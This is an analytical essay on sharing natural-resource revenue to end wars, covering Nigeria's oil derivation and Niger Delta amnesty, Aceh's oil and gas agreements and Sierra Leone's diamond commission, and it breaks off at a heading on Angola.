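Nigeria's oil-producing states receive 13 percent of the revenue from their own oil. Unlike the Kurdish region's share of Iraq's budget, this share is a constitutional minimum, and no government has lowered it since payments began in 2000. Yet over the following years an insurgency grew in the Niger Delta, the southern region that produces almost all of the country's oil. Attacks fell sharply only in 2009, when the federal government offered to pay the fighters.

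### From 50 percent to 1.5 percent, then to 13

Derivation is older than Nigeria's oil industry. Colonial officials argued about it in the 1940s, when the regions depended on cocoa, groundnuts and palm oil. After independence in 1960, each region received half the revenue from minerals on its territory. SweetCrude Reports, an energy news outlet, puts oil revenue in 1960–65 at 91.4 million naira, of which the government paid exactly half to the producing regions.

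The army took power in 1966 and later cut the share in stages. The war against secessionist Biafra had been expensive, and in the early 1970s the military government also took all the revenue from offshore oil. By the mid-1980s the oil-producing areas were due only 1.5 percent, which rose to 3 percent in 1992. Ethnic politics probably made the cuts easier. Cocoa and groundnuts had come mainly from the homelands of the largest ethnic groups, but much of the oil lay under the land of smaller groups, such as the Ijaw and the Ogoni. These groups had little influence over the federal government. In 1999 Human Rights Watch reported that many in these communities felt strongly that the government took the wealth from their land and never returned it.

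The 1999 constitution, which restored civilian rule, set the present minimum of 13 percent. Lowering it would take a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds majorities in both houses of parliament and approval from at least 24 of the 36 state assemblies. The percentage was therefore fairly secure, but the federal government and the states could still argue about which oil counted. In *Attorney-General of the Federation v. Attorney-General of Abia State*, the federal government sued all 36 states over the seaward boundary of the coastal states. The Supreme Court put the boundary at the low-water mark, so the states lost their claim to derivation from offshore oil. A 2004 law restored much of that claim by counting oil under water up to 200 metres deep.

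### Who gets 100 naira of oil revenue

Oil revenue goes into the Federation Account, a pool that the federal, state and local governments share. The producing states first get their 13 percent. A formula from the early 2000s then divides the rest. If 100 naira comes in, the split is:

| Recipient | Share of the remaining 87 naira | Amount (naira) |
|---|---|---|
| Producing states, as derivation | – | 13.00 |
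| Federal government | 52.68% | 45.83 |
| All 36 states | 26.72% | 23.25 |
| Local governments | 20.60% | 17.92 |

A state that produced a quarter of the oil would get 3.25 naira in derivation, plus about 0.65 naira from the money for all states if that were divided equally. Its total of 3.90 naira would be six times what a state without oil would get. The money goes to the state treasury, where the governor has great influence over it, and the constitution does not require the state to spend any of it near the oil wells.

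These are large sums. Rivers State, one of the main producers, had a budget of about 1.3 billion dollars in 2006, or roughly 250 dollars per resident. But the oil states did not always get their full share, because for 15 years the federal government spent money from an oil savings account without first deducting it. In December 2022 the presidency said it had refunded 477 billion naira to nine states and still owed them 287 billion. About nine-tenths of the refund went to four states: Akwa Ibom, Delta, Rivers and Bayelsa.

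### Why violence grew after the share rose

People in the delta had protested against the oil industry since at least 1990. After 1999 the conflict grew more violent, as armed groups kidnapped oil workers, bombed pipelines and fought the army. In 2005 several commanders joined forces as the Movement for the Emancipation of the Niger Delta (MEND). Its best-known attack, on the Bonga offshore platform in 2008, stopped 10 percent of Nigeria's oil production in a day. About 1,000 people died in the conflict that year, and militants took some 300 hostages.

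One explanation is that state governments stole the money. Diepreye Alamieyeseigha, governor of Bayelsa until 2005, and James Ibori, governor of Delta until 2007, both later pleaded guilty to crimes involving large sums. Federal spending on the region had similar problems. The Niger Delta Development Commission, which the federal government set up in 2000 to build roads, clinics and other projects, had received about 6 trillion naira by 2019, and a government audit found serious failings in how more than 13,000 of its projects were carried out. The rise from 3 to 13 percent may have changed very little for people living beside the oil wells.

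Pollution also angered people. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, describes Otuabagi, a village near Nigeria's first commercial oil well, where repeated spills since 1956 have emptied the creeks of fish and ruined the farmland. But spills had harmed villages for decades before the insurgency, so they do not explain its timing.

Poverty has the same weakness, since much of northern Nigeria was poorer than the delta. The extent of the delta's poverty is also uncertain. One estimate put 70 percent of its people below the poverty line, while an official figure from 2010 was 43 percent.

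Elections fit the timing better. Before the 2003 vote, politicians in Rivers State armed and paid local gangs to intimidate opponents and rig the results. Afterwards many stopped paying, but the gangs kept the guns. The higher derivation share may have made this worse by making governorships more valuable, which gave politicians more reason to hire gunmen. In the example above, a state with a quarter of the oil would get about 1.47 naira at 3 percent derivation and 3.90 at 13 percent.

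Stolen oil let these groups survive without politicians' support. Thieves cut into a pipeline, attach a valve and run the oil through a hose to a barge, then sell it to illegal refineries or to tankers offshore. The oil price rose from under $20 a barrel in 1999 to more than $140 in mid-2008, which made the theft far more profitable.

The new share may also have raised expectations. At a national conference in 2005, delegates from the delta demanded 25 percent immediately and 50 percent within a few years. They walked out when the conference offered 17 percent.

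Elections and stolen oil seem to best explain why the violence grew when it did. Pollution and missing money help explain why the armed groups found so many recruits and so much local sympathy. The 13 percent share did little to address these causes, because it went to governors rather than to the people who were fighting or the villages that sheltered them.

### The 2009 amnesty

President Umaru Yar'Adua announced an amnesty in June 2009, after years of military action had failed to protect the oil industry. Militants who handed in their weapons between 6 August and 4 October got a pardon, education or job training, and a monthly stipend of 65,000 naira, worth about 428 dollars at the time (Walls and During, 2020, *The Presidential Amnesty Programme of 2009 and Nigerian Oil Production*). The national minimum wage was then 7,500 naira.

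*Do Amnesty Policies Reduce Conflict?* (Iloanugo, Dutta and Haque, 2020) reports that 20,192 people signed up in the first phase and 6,166 in a second phase in November 2010. Paying all 26,358 the full stipend would have cost about 21 billion naira a year, but the government spent 90 billion on the programme in 2011. Most of the money must have gone to other things, such as training, scholarships, housing and administration.

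Some commanders got much more than a stipend. In *Delta boys*, Rexer and Hvinden (2020) identified 41 commanders, 23 of whom received the amnesty. In 2012 the government gave seven top commanders contracts to guard pipelines, which Rexer and Hvinden regard mainly as another way of paying them. One of the seven, Government Ekpemupolo, known as Tompolo, reportedly spent 12 million dollars on six former Norwegian navy torpedo boats and a support vessel.

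The fighters gave up relatively few weapons. The government collected a little over 3,000 automatic weapons and other military equipment, about one for every eight or nine people who enrolled. One commander who controlled several camps handed in a single AK-47. Like the southern Sudanese and the Kurds, the militants could still fight if the payments stopped.

### Fewer attacks, more stolen oil

Attacks on the oil industry averaged 4.9 a month before the amnesty. Rexer and Hvinden estimate that they immediately fell by 3 to 7 a month. The higher estimate exceeds the average because attacks had been increasing just before the announcement. Violence unrelated to oil did not drop similarly, and the decline in oil attacks came from areas where commanders had accepted the amnesty, so it was probably not part of a general decline in violence. But the army had attacked major militant camps that May,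 which may have made commanders more willing to accept the offer.

Iloanugo and colleagues compared the delta's local government areas with and without oil fields from 2005 to 2016. After the amnesty, the chance that an area with oil fields had any rebel or militia violence in a given year fell by 27 percentage points relative to areas without them. They found no clear fall in the chance of deadly violence.

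They also concluded that the benefit did not last, but the evidence for this is weaker. In a model that split the period in two, the estimated reduction was 24 points in 2010–13 and 18 points in 2014–16. The second figure was not statistically significant, partly because it was less precise. The amnesty's effect may have faded, but these results are also consistent with most of it lasting.

Oil production recovered quickly. Walls and During estimate that the amnesty left the delta's output about 40 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. This made the programme cheap for the government, which spent about 825 million dollars on it from late 2009 to 2011. Militancy had cut production by an estimated 650,000 barrels a day. At 70 dollars a barrel, 18 days of that lost production would have been worth as much as the government spent, although oil companies would have received part of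 the money.

It is less clear how much the delta's residents gained. Iloanugo and colleagues found that areas with oil fields became brighter at night in satellite images, which they interpret as economic growth. But the satellites also pick up gas flares, so some of the extra light may have come from the oil industry.

Oil theft increased as attacks fell. Rexer and Hvinden used official records of sabotaged pipelines and found that theft rose more in areas where commanders had accepted the amnesty. They put the increase at 40 percent of the average in one part of the paper and 138 percent in another, so only the direction is clear. The sabotage was concentrated on the large pipelines that carry the most valuable flows, which suggests organised theft rather than villagers damaging pipes in protest.

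The increase was 73 percent smaller where a commander had a contract to guard pipelines. This does not prove that the contracts worked, because the government tended to give them to stronger commanders, and the difference was only weakly significant. But if the contracts did reduce theft, why did the government not offer more of them?

Rexer and Hvinden argue that the government tolerated some oil theft as an unofficial part of the peace deal, because paying a commander to stop wasn't worthwhile if other gangs would replace him. Suppose a commander steals oil worth 100 and makes 40 from it, since stolen oil leaks and sells at a discount. The government would have to pay him at least 40 to stop. If nobody replaced him, it would save 100, so the payment would be worthwhile. If smaller gangs moved in and stole oil worth 70, it would save only 30, which is less than the payment. In support of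 this, they found that theft rose most where young men's wages were low and gangs could therefore recruit cheaply.

### The attacks of 2016 and the return of the pipeline guards

Muhammadu Buhari, who became president in 2015, was more sceptical of the amnesty. The pipeline contracts lapsed, stipends arrived late, and in January 2016 a court ordered Tompolo's arrest on fraud charges, which he denied. In February a new group, the Niger Delta Avengers, blew up an undersea pipeline at the Forcados export terminal. In May Buhari's government announced a 70 percent cut to amnesty funding.

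Rexer and Hvinden estimate that this announcement led to between 2.1 and 10.5 more attacks a month, an increase roughly as large as the fall in 2009. This is good evidence that armed groups could still do serious damage, but weaker evidence that the cut caused the crisis, because the Avengers had begun their campaign three months earlier. The lost contracts and the case against Tompolo may have mattered as much. The government later opened talks with delta leaders and restored much of the funding, and the attacks subsided.

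The guard contracts also returned in 2022, when the state oil company hired Tantita Security Services, a firm linked to Tompolo, reportedly for 48 billion naira a year. Within weeks the guards helped uncover an illegal four-kilometre pipeline from Forcados to the sea, which the state oil company said had operated for nine years.

National oil production had fallen below one million barrels a day that year and later recovered. The guards probably helped, but the armed forces also stepped up their operations, so the contract does not explain all of the recovery. The contract also could not remove all the thieves. Rexer and Hvinden describe collusion between oil thieves, security forces and oil companies' subcontractors.

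### A fund for the communities near the wells

The Petroleum Industry Act of 2021 was meant to get money to communities without going through governors or commanders. Each oil company must set up a trust for the communities where it operates and pay into it 3 percent of the previous year's operating costs. Delta leaders had wanted 10 percent.

The amount the trust receives depends as much on the base as on the percentage. If a barrel sells for 70 dollars and has operating costs of 20 dollars, the trust gets 60 cents, less than 1 percent of the price. If the price doubles and costs do not change, the trust still gets 60 cents. Communities therefore have some protection when the price falls but do not share in the gains when it rises.

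Communities also have limited control over the trust, since the company appoints its board after consulting them. If sabotage or unrest damages oil facilities, the repair costs come out of the community's share. This gives residents a reason to protect the pipelines, but it also punishes them for thefts by armed gangs, which they may be unable to stop.

The trusts have been slow to start. An official at the oil regulator counted 163 of them in July 2026 (Premium Times, *INGENTIA Energies inaugurates PML 66 HCDT board, pledges transparency*, 2026), and by late August there were 172 (Nnamani, *NUPRC registers 172 trusts, moves to end host community crisis*, 2026). But one operator presented its assessment of communities' needs only in July 2026, about four years after the legal deadline for setting up its trust (Simon, *Four years after PIA deadline, OML 13 operator unveils host communities'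 needs*, 2026).

Registration also does not show that a trust has built anything useful. Simon (2026), in *Experts challenge Akwa Ibom HCDTs to diversify funding beyond oil money*, reports that in August two civil-society groups urged trusts in Akwa Ibom to improve their governance, accountability and delivery of projects. The regulator's official told reporters that companies had committed "billions of naira". A better test would be how much each trust has received and spent, and whether nearby sabotage has fallen.

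### Did the amnesty reward violence?

The amnesty paid people for having been dangerous. Rexer and Hvinden found that militant camps with more allies nearby, which had done more damage to oil production, were more likely to receive amnesty and a guard contract. Villages that had suffered the same pollution without taking up arms got nothing comparable. Ross and colleagues warn that when one group wins a larger share by pressing its claim, others may press theirs.

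Iloanugo and colleagues model how this could become a cycle. An amnesty has a fixed cost, so the government will offer one only when there are enough militants. If an amnesty costs 10 billion naira to set up, and each militant costs 2 million to fight but 1 million to pay, it becomes cheaper than fighting once there are more than 10,000 militants. The current militants go home when they are paid, but the payments don't reduce the poverty that produces new ones, so the number of militants grows until another amnesty is worthwhile.

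Some of the Nigerian evidence fits this account. More than 6,000 people enrolled a year after the original deadline, the Avengers appeared in 2016, and former fighters are still making demands. In August 2026 Sobomabo Jackrich, who leads the Niger Delta Liberation Force, complained to the president that the programme had left out more than 4,000 former militants. The Sun Nigeria's *Amnesty* (2026) reports that he warned further delay could threaten peace.

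But these cases do not show that the payments created many new militants. Some late applicants may have fought before 2009 and distrusted the first offer, and others may never have fought. The Avengers emerged when the government was withdrawing benefits, so a broken promise explains their emergence at least as well as an overly generous one. Several northern states later offered amnesties to armed gangs, perhaps following the delta's example, but the violence there had other causes. Boko Haram, the jihadist group in the north-east, launched its uprising in July 2009, before the first delta militant had enrolled.

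The amnesty's defenders have the stronger case on the first few years. Military force had failed, attacks fell almost immediately, and the amnesty saved far more oil revenue than it cost. *Presidential Amnesty Programme and Peacebuilding Outcomes in the Niger Delta* (Ifeze, 2026), which reviews evidence from Rivers State, also credits the programme with a decisive role in reducing militancy. Refusing to pay might have discouraged future groups, but the government would probably have lost several billion dollars a year.

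The case is weaker for the long run, because the government paid fighters to stop without a clear plan for ending the payments. According to Vanguard's *NIGER-DELTA* (2026), a new study by a researcher named Moshood explains why former militants can never go back to fighting. The 2016 attacks make that hard to accept for the years when commanders still had their weapons and followers, but it may be truer now that many of the original fighters are middle-aged.

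Seventeen years after the amnesty, the government is still arguing with former commanders about money. A group calling itself the Coalition of Ex-militant Leaders planned a protest in the capital for 30 November 2026 over unpaid entitlements. The Presidential Amnesty Programme called the plan blackmail (Folaranmi, 2026, *Presidential Amnesty Programme dismisses planned protest as work of misguided elements*). It accused the leaders of trying to divert public funds to themselves. The programme says the money is for scholarships (Alechenu, 2026, *PAP*).

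## Aceh: the same 70 percent refused in 2001 and accepted in 2005

Nigeria's government paid the delta's commanders, but other politicians kept running the oil states. In Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra, former rebels won control of the provincial government. Indonesia had offered the province 70 percent of its oil and gas revenue in 2001, and the rebels refused. In August 2005 they signed an agreement with the same figure, and the war has not resumed. The province, the rebel group and the headline percentage were the same both times, so the case can help show what else made the second deal acceptable.

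### The gas field and the war

In the early 1970s the American company Mobil, now part of ExxonMobil, found a giant gas field at Arun on Aceh's north-east coast. A plant nearby cooled the gas into liquid for export, mainly to Japan and South Korea, and nearly all the government's income from the gas went to Jakarta. Hasan di Tiro, an Acehnese businessman who had reportedly lost a bid for a contract at the plant, founded the Free Aceh Movement (GAM) in 1976 and declared Aceh's independence.

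Wennmann considers the gas a central factor in the origin and course of the war. It increased the revenue that Jakarta took out of the province and brought in more soldiers to guard the fields. But the Acehnese had other grievances. They had rebelled in 1953, long before anyone found the gas, after Jakarta merged their province into North Sumatra. The army's killings and torture in the 1990s probably won GAM more recruits than the revenue dispute did. The war killed perhaps 15,000 people.

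The rebels could disrupt gas production, though they could not sell the gas themselves. In March 2001 ExxonMobil closed its onshore fields for about four months because of attacks.

### The 2001 autonomy law

President Megawati Sukarnoputri signed a special autonomy law for Aceh that August. It gave the province 70 percent of oil and gas revenue for eight years and 50 percent after that. The 2005 agreement was slightly more generous because its 70 percent share had no end date.

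The percentage applied to what the state earned from the wells after taxes. Suppose gas sold for 100 dollars, and the state received 50 after the company took its costs and profit. If 10 of the 50 was tax, Aceh got 70 percent of the remaining 40, or 28 dollars.

GAM rejected the law for several reasons, according to Wennmann. Jakarta had written it without GAM or Acehnese civil society. The law was unclear about whether the share covered all of the province's production. Jakarta would collect the money before passing it on, so many Acehnese suspected it would use the payments for political ends. The law also left the army in place and did not provide for an investigation of past atrocities.

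The law took effect despite the rebels' refusal. From 2002 the provincial government received the larger share, while the war continued and then got worse. The governor at the time, Abdullah Puteh, later went to prison for corruption over the purchase of a helicopter. So the 2001 law gave money to the rebels' local opponents, much as Nigeria's 13 percent went to governors. The 2005 deal brought Aceh little new revenue, but it gave GAM a chance to control the government that received the money.

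The law may have made a settlement harder for a while. According to Wennmann, parliament and the army treated it as a generous final offer and pressed the government to concede nothing more. A ceasefire signed in December 2002 ended the following May, when the government declared a military emergency in Aceh. The East-West Center, a research institute in Hawaii, counts the ceasefire as the second failed accord in three years, after a "humanitarian pause" in 2000 that stopped the violence only briefly.

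### What the rebels got in 2005

Former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari mediated talks in Helsinki that began in January 2005. The talks produced a *Memorandum of Understanding* between the Government of Indonesia and the Free Aceh Movement. It is only a few pages long and deals with oil and gas revenue in a single sentence.

| | 2001 law | 2005 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Aceh's share of oil and gas revenue | 70 percent for eight years, then 50 | 70 percent, with no end date |
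| Who drafted it | Jakarta | Jakarta and GAM |
| Rebels' route to office | No party of their own | Local parties within 18 months; any Acehnese could stand in 2006 |
| Troops | No reduction | Withdrawal in four stages, matched to disarmament |
| Checks on the revenue | Jakarta's own accounts | Outside auditors |
| Disputes | No outside referee | Binding rulings by the head of the monitoring mission, then by Ahtisaari |

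GAM agreed to demobilise 3,000 fighters and hand over 840 weapons between 15 September and 31 December 2005. The government would withdraw soldiers and police whose units were not normally based in Aceh. It would do this in four stages, each after monitors had verified the matching stage of disarmament. If the government had stopped halfway, the rebels would still have had about half of the weapons they had promised to give up.

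This sequence protected the rebels only while they were disarming. By January 2006 they had officially given up their guns, and the agreement allowed 14,700 soldiers and 9,100 police to stay. The monitors, from the European Union and five Southeast Asian countries, were unarmed and left in December 2006. They could rule on violations and embarrass whoever broke the deal, but they could not force Jakarta to pay.

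Political office gave the rebels longer-lasting protection. Indonesian law required parties to have branches across the country, which in practice kept a purely Acehnese movement off the ballot. The agreement let such a movement run, and *Reconfiguring politics* (Aguswandi and Large, 2008) describes it as a basis for reshaping the province's politics. Irwandi Yusuf, a GAM propagandist who had escaped from prison when the tsunami wrecked it, won the governorship in December 2006, four days before the monitors' mission ended. In 2009 GAM's own party won 33 of the 69 seats in the provincial parliament.

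The revenue now went into a budget that former rebels controlled. Acehnese voters elected the governor, so Jakarta would have had to overturn an election to remove one, whereas in South Sudan Kiir could dismiss the opposition's ministers because he appointed them. Aceh's former rebels also had salaries, contracts and influence that they would lose if they went back to war.

Holding office did not protect the payments, because Jakarta still collected the money. The agreement required Aceh's parliament to consent to national laws about the province, but the 2006 law implementing it required only that the parliament be consulted. Control over the gas also came late. Wennmann quotes a complaint that the agreement did not establish who could license new exploration. The 2006 law, excerpted in Forest Trends' *Mention of Natural Resources in Ceasefire & Peace Agreements*, made the two governments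 joint managers and required both to approve new contracts. Jakarta issued the detailed regulation only in 2015, a year after Arun shipped its last cargo of liquefied gas.

### The offensive, a new president and the tsunami

Much had also changed besides the terms of the agreement. The offensive that began in May 2003 hurt GAM badly and cut its fighters off from villages that had fed them and paid them taxes. The army claimed to have killed nearly 2,000 rebels in the first year, though that figure probably includes many civilians.

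Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono became president in October 2004. He and his vice president, Jusuf Kalla, were more willing to negotiate than Megawati had been, and Kalla had already sent people to find out whether GAM was open to talks. Yudhoyono was a retired general and soon replaced an army chief who opposed concessions, so his promise to withdraw troops was more believable.

Then, on 26 December 2004, an earthquake and tsunami killed about 170,000 people in Aceh. GAM declared a ceasefire, many foreign aid workers and journalists entered a province that the army had largely closed, and donors pledged about $7 billion. Both sides had a strong reason not to be seen blocking relief. The agreement states that rebuilding could succeed only if the conflict was settled peacefully, and it gave GAM representatives a place in the reconstruction agency.

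### How far the causes can be told apart

At least seven things differed between 2001 and 2005, and with only two offers to compare, we can't calculate how much each contributed to the acceptance. But other evidence rules out some of the simpler explanations.

The tsunami alone was not enough to bring about a settlement. It also struck Sri Lanka, where the government and the Tamil Tigers quarrelled over who would distribute the aid and were back at war in 2006. In Aceh, the two sides had started exploring talks before the tsunami, which probably sped up the talks and gave both sides more to lose by walking out.

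Military losses don't explain the peace on their own either. PA-X's *Memorandum of Understanding*, a database entry on the agreement, describes how GAM came close to defeat in 1979 and later regained its strength. A weaker GAM would settle for less, but the bargaining model suggests that a stronger government would also offer less. Jakarta instead offered more in 2005 than in 2001. One explanation is that GAM learned from the offensive that it could not win independence, and the government learned that a year of emergency rule had not eliminated GAM.

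Judging by the talks, the political terms seem to have mattered most to the rebels. They stopped insisting on independence in February 2005, and the hardest remaining issue was whether to allow local political parties, a dispute that nearly ended the talks in July. The revenue share caused much less trouble.

The percentage hardly changed, so it cannot explain why the rebels changed their minds. A large share may still have been necessary. GAM might have walked out if Jakarta had offered 20 percent in 2005, though nobody can test that. Most likely, GAM's losses and the new government made a deal possible, the tsunami sped it up, and elections and the troop withdrawal made it tolerable for rebels who were about to disarm.

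### Sharing a field that was nearly empty

By the time of the agreement, little gas was left to share. Production had peaked in the 1990s, and Wennmann cites an ExxonMobil estimate that about 90 percent of the recoverable gas was gone. The company expected to close the fields in 2016.

The same percentage was therefore worth less in 2005 than in 2001. Suppose the state's income from the field was 100 in 2001 and fell by 10 every year until it reached 10 in 2010, the last year of payments. The 2001 offer would have given Aceh 70 percent of the 520 earned in the first eight years and half of the final 30, or 379 in total. A permanent 70 percent starting in 2005 would have applied to the remaining 210 and yielded 147. Removing the later reduction to 50 percent would have added only 6, though it looks like an important concession on paper. Income actually fell more slowly than this because energy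 prices rose, but the rebels still accepted a much smaller sum than they had refused.

A shrinking resource can make peace easier, because there is less to gain from breaking a deal. In the earlier bargaining example, fighting over a rent of 100 was worth 30 a year to the rebels. With the same odds and costs but a rent of 20, it would be worth 0.4 × 20 − 10 = −2, so they would not fight for the money. Aceh's history fits this only partly, since the fiercest fighting came after production had begun to fall, and falling revenue does not stop people who fight for independence or revenge.

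Gas could become a source of dispute again. Since 2023 Mubadala Energy, a company from Abu Dhabi, has reported large finds in deep water north of Sumatra. These lie outside the area covered by Aceh's 70 percent share, which applies only to its land and to its territorial sea, within 12 nautical miles of the coast.

### A share of the national budget instead

The 2006 law also gave Aceh a special autonomy fund, which the Helsinki agreement does not mention. The fund is based on the general allocation fund, the main grant that Jakarta divides among all of Indonesia's provinces and districts. On top of its regular share, Aceh receives a sum equal to 2 percent of the whole grant each year from 2008 to 2022, and 1 percent from 2023 to 2027.

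| Year | Special autonomy fund (trillion rupiah) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3.6 | 2 percent |
| 2013 | 6.2 | 2 percent |
| 2019 | 8.4 | 2 percent |
| 2022 | 7.6 | 2 percent |
| 2023 | 4.0 | 1 percent |

The fund paid about 96 trillion rupiah in its first 15 years. In 2019 it provided roughly 110 dollars per resident and about half of the provincial government's budget. That was far more than Aceh earned from oil and gas that year. The fund rises and falls with a large national grant, while Sudan's oil split tied the south's income to one commodity. Its formula is fixed, so Aceh, unlike the Iraqi Kurds, did not have to bargain over its percentage every year.

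The formula also provides a rough test of whether the money keeps the peace. In 2023 the fund fell by almost half, and no armed movement returned. The test is imperfect because people had known since 2006 that the cut was coming, and Acehnese leaders hoped to reverse it. But if peace depended mainly on the size of the transfer, violence would probably have increased.

### Commanders, contractors and the poor

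Many former commanders set up construction companies and won contracts, first from tsunami reconstruction and then from the provincial budget, sometimes by intimidating rivals. Others became district heads, legislators or officials. Muzakir Manaf, GAM's last military commander, is now the governor. Irwandi returned as governor in 2017, but anti-corruption investigators arrested him a year later, and a court convicted him of taking bribes linked to projects paid for by the special autonomy fund. This fits Haaß and Ottmann's finding that corruption tends to rise when rebels join a government.

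Ordinary fighters got less. The agreement promised each of them farmland, a job or, if they could not work, social security. In 2015 a former fighter known as Din Minimi led a small armed band that demanded help for veterans and war widows. He surrendered that December. CNN Indonesia's *Mualem Temui Prabowo Bahas Bendera Aceh-Dana Abadi Eks Kombatan GAM* (2026) reports that in November, 21 years after the agreement, Manaf proposed a permanent endowment for former fighters to President Prabowo Subianto.

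Aceh's official poverty rate fell from about 29 percent in 2005 to about 12 percent in early 2025, before severe floods hit the province that November. The national rate fell from about 16 to 8.5 percent over the same period. Aceh narrowed the gap but remained the poorest province in Sumatra despite years of large transfers. National growth and tsunami aid account for some of the improvement, so the fund's contribution is hard to measure and may have been modest.

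The peace held anyway, which suggests that it did not depend on most people becoming prosperous. It may have depended more on satisfying the few hundred men who could have restarted the war. Money from the fund and from contracts probably helped satisfy them, but these men got access to it through elections. Aceh is therefore decent evidence that a revenue promise works better when the former rebels hold the offices that spend the money, but weak evidence that a revenue share produces peace, since the war continued for three years while Aceh had the share.

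### The fund's renewal

The fund expires at the end of 2027. The provincial government proposed renewing it at 2.5 percent of the national grant and presented this as a way to reduce poverty (*Pemerintah Aceh Dorong Otsus 2,5 Persen dalam Revisi UUPA untuk Tekan Kemiskinan*). If the grant were 400 trillion rupiah, the fund would rise from 4 trillion a year to 10 trillion.

The proposal has powerful supporters. On 8 September 2026 all eight party groups in the national parliament agreed that parliament would sponsor a bill to amend the 2006 law, according to *RUU Perubahan UUPA Jadi Usul DPR, 8 Fraksi Soroti Dana Otsus* (2026). Prabowo's party, Gerindra, backed 2.5 percent. The opposition-leaning PDI-P wanted regular reviews of what the money achieves. *Otsus Aceh Berakhir 2027, Pemerintah Kejar Pembahasan Tahun Ini* (Asmaaysi 2026) reported in August that the options also included a fund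 with no time limit, and that the law minister hoped to finish the bill in 2026. Political office has again helped the former rebels, because Manaf, a long-standing ally of Prabowo, can take Aceh's case to him directly.

The government has not yet settled its own position. On 4 December the home affairs minister, Tito Karnavian, was still leading work on the list of issues it will bring to the debate with parliament (Pambudi, 2026, *Mendagri Pimpin Finalisasi DIM RUU Perubahan UU Pemerintahan Aceh*). One aim of the revision is to strengthen Aceh's finances (Baiquni, 2026, *Tito Karnavian Finalisasi DIM RUU Pemerintahan Aceh, Kapasitas Fiskal Jadi Fokus*), but the final rate is undecided. An older dispute over the provincial flag is also unresolved. The 2005 agreement allowed Aceh a flag, but Jakarta has resisted it because Aceh chose GAM's wartime design. Missing the minister's deadline would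 not interrupt the payments immediately, because the present formula still covers the 2027 budget.

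## Sierra Leone and Angola: giving rebel leaders control of diamonds

Aceh's former rebels had to win elections before they could spend the province's money. In Angola in 1994 and Sierra Leone in 1999, governments offered rebel movements posts in charge of the minerals that had paid for their wars. Neither agreement promised the rebels a percentage of the diamond income, which made these deals roughly the reverse of Nigeria's arrangement, where the oil states get money but no control over the oilfields.

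A post like this can be worth a lot if its holder decides who gets a mining licence and which companies export the stones, because he can take bribes for each decision. It is worth much less if the government ignores him.

### Sankoh's commission

The Revolutionary United Front (RUF) invaded eastern Sierra Leone from Liberia in March 1991 with about 100 fighters. By the end of the year it held much of the diamond-rich south and east, and it became infamous for mutilating civilians. The government also paid for the war with diamonds, giving mining concessions in return for the services of a South African mercenary company.

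By April 1999 the government had lost about 70 percent of the country. Nigeria, which supplied most of the West African force protecting it, was likely to withdraw. President Ahmad Tejan Kabbah therefore negotiated with the RUF's leader, Foday Sankoh, who was in prison appealing against a death sentence. The rebels asked for eleven senior posts in state bodies, including the governorship of the central bank, according to Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation. The government at first refused to share power at all. One official who attended the talks said they went very easily once Sankoh had secured the chairmanship of a new minerals commission (Binningsbø and Dupuy 2009, *Using Power-Sharing to Win a War*).

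The two sides signed the *Peace Agreement Between the Government of Sierra Leone and the Revolutionary United Front* (1999) in Lomé, Togo, on 7 July. It pardoned Sankoh, gave him the status of vice president and made him answerable only to the president. The commission's powers looked broad. Nobody could legally mine, sell or export gold or diamonds without its approval, and all earlier concessions became void. It would authorise licences for small-scale miners, approve the companies that handled the government's exports and publish monthly reports on every transaction.

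But Sankoh could not run the commission alone. Its board had two members from the government, two from the RUF's future party, two from other parties and three from civil society. Counting Sankoh, the RUF had three of the ten seats, so the other members could outvote it.

The RUF also had no claim to the proceeds. Miners had to sell all their stones to the government, and the income from reselling them went into a treasury account for schools, health care, infrastructure and war victims. If Sankoh had obeyed the agreement, his movement would have given up its main source of income in exchange for government jobs.

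The agreement also left the mines ministry in place while making the commission "autonomous" in regulating strategic minerals. Binningsbø and Dupuy say Sankoh's post gave him de facto control over the diamond areas, but note in a footnote that the ministry kept control of the mines. Neither office probably mattered much in areas that the RUF held by force.

### Ten months of sharing power

Kabbah appointed Sankoh in October 1999, and Sankoh soon complained that the commission had no suitable offices. The agreement had promised the RUF a senior ministry "such as finance, foreign affairs and justice". The government gave it trade and industry, arguing that "such as" allowed any post of similar standing. Peace Accords Matrix's *Powersharing Transitional Government* lists energy and lands as the rebels' other full ministries. Kabbah also enlarged the cabinet from 18 to 21 members, which diluted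 the rebels' votes, and former rebels said the government shut their ministers out of some cabinet meetings.

The RUF did not keep its promises either. The country's estimated 45,000 fighters were supposed to disarm by 15 December, but only 13,000 had done so by late January. The RUF also went on mining. A United Nations panel reported in December 2000 that estimates of the RUF's diamond income ranged from 25 million to 125 million dollars a year, and that most of the stones left through Liberia.

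In May 2000 the RUF took about 500 UN peacekeepers hostage. Protesters marched to Sankoh's house in Freetown, the capital, where his guards shot 21 civilians dead. Sankoh fled, but the authorities caught him ten days later and also arrested the RUF's other representatives in the government. British troops, who had come to evacuate foreigners, helped defend the city.

Even after Sankoh's arrest, the RUF still held half the country and 90 percent of the diamond areas in early autumn. It weakened over the following year as Guinea's army attacked it along the border, Britain retrained the government's army, and the UN force grew to about 17,500. International sanctions on uncertified diamonds and on Liberia also reduced the RUF's money and supplies. About 24,000 RUF fighters eventually disarmed, and Kabbah declared the war over on 18 January 2002. The RUF's party won no seats in the election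 that May.

### Why the rebels could keep both the office and the mines

Diamonds in riverbeds are about as easy to loot as any legal resource. Le Billon lists several features that help rebels exploit a resource, including that it takes little capital to extract, is worth a lot for its weight, is spread over a wide area and lies near a border. Sierra Leone's diamonds had all of these. People could dig them up with shovels and sieves, and a courier could carry very valuable stones into Liberia in a pocket.

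Suppose the rebels' diamonds would fetch 100 a year if sold legally, but smugglers pay only 60. The office is worth another 20 in salary and favours. If the leader takes the office and hands over the mines, he gets 20, but he gets 80 if he keeps both. If the government finds out and dismisses him, he still makes 60 from smuggling, so the threat of dismissal can't make him give up the mines.

The RUF could sell its diamonds whether or not its peace deal survived, so it had much less to lose from a collapse than Sudan's southern rebels, who could not export oil themselves. This may help explain why Le Billon found that parties carried out deals over resources like diamonds less often.

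In the example, a revenue share might have worked better than public office. The government could have paid the rebels 65 for stones worth 100 and kept 35, leaving both better off than they were with smuggling. But the government would have had to pay only on delivery, and many citizens would have hated paying people who had cut off their neighbours' hands.

Even a generous payment to Sankoh might not have been enough, because his commanders held the mines. A commander who gave up a mine would lose his income even if Sankoh kept an office in Freetown. River diamonds can give many armed men their own source of money, whereas an oil company can pay one account for a whole field.

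### Angola: 167 posts for UNITA

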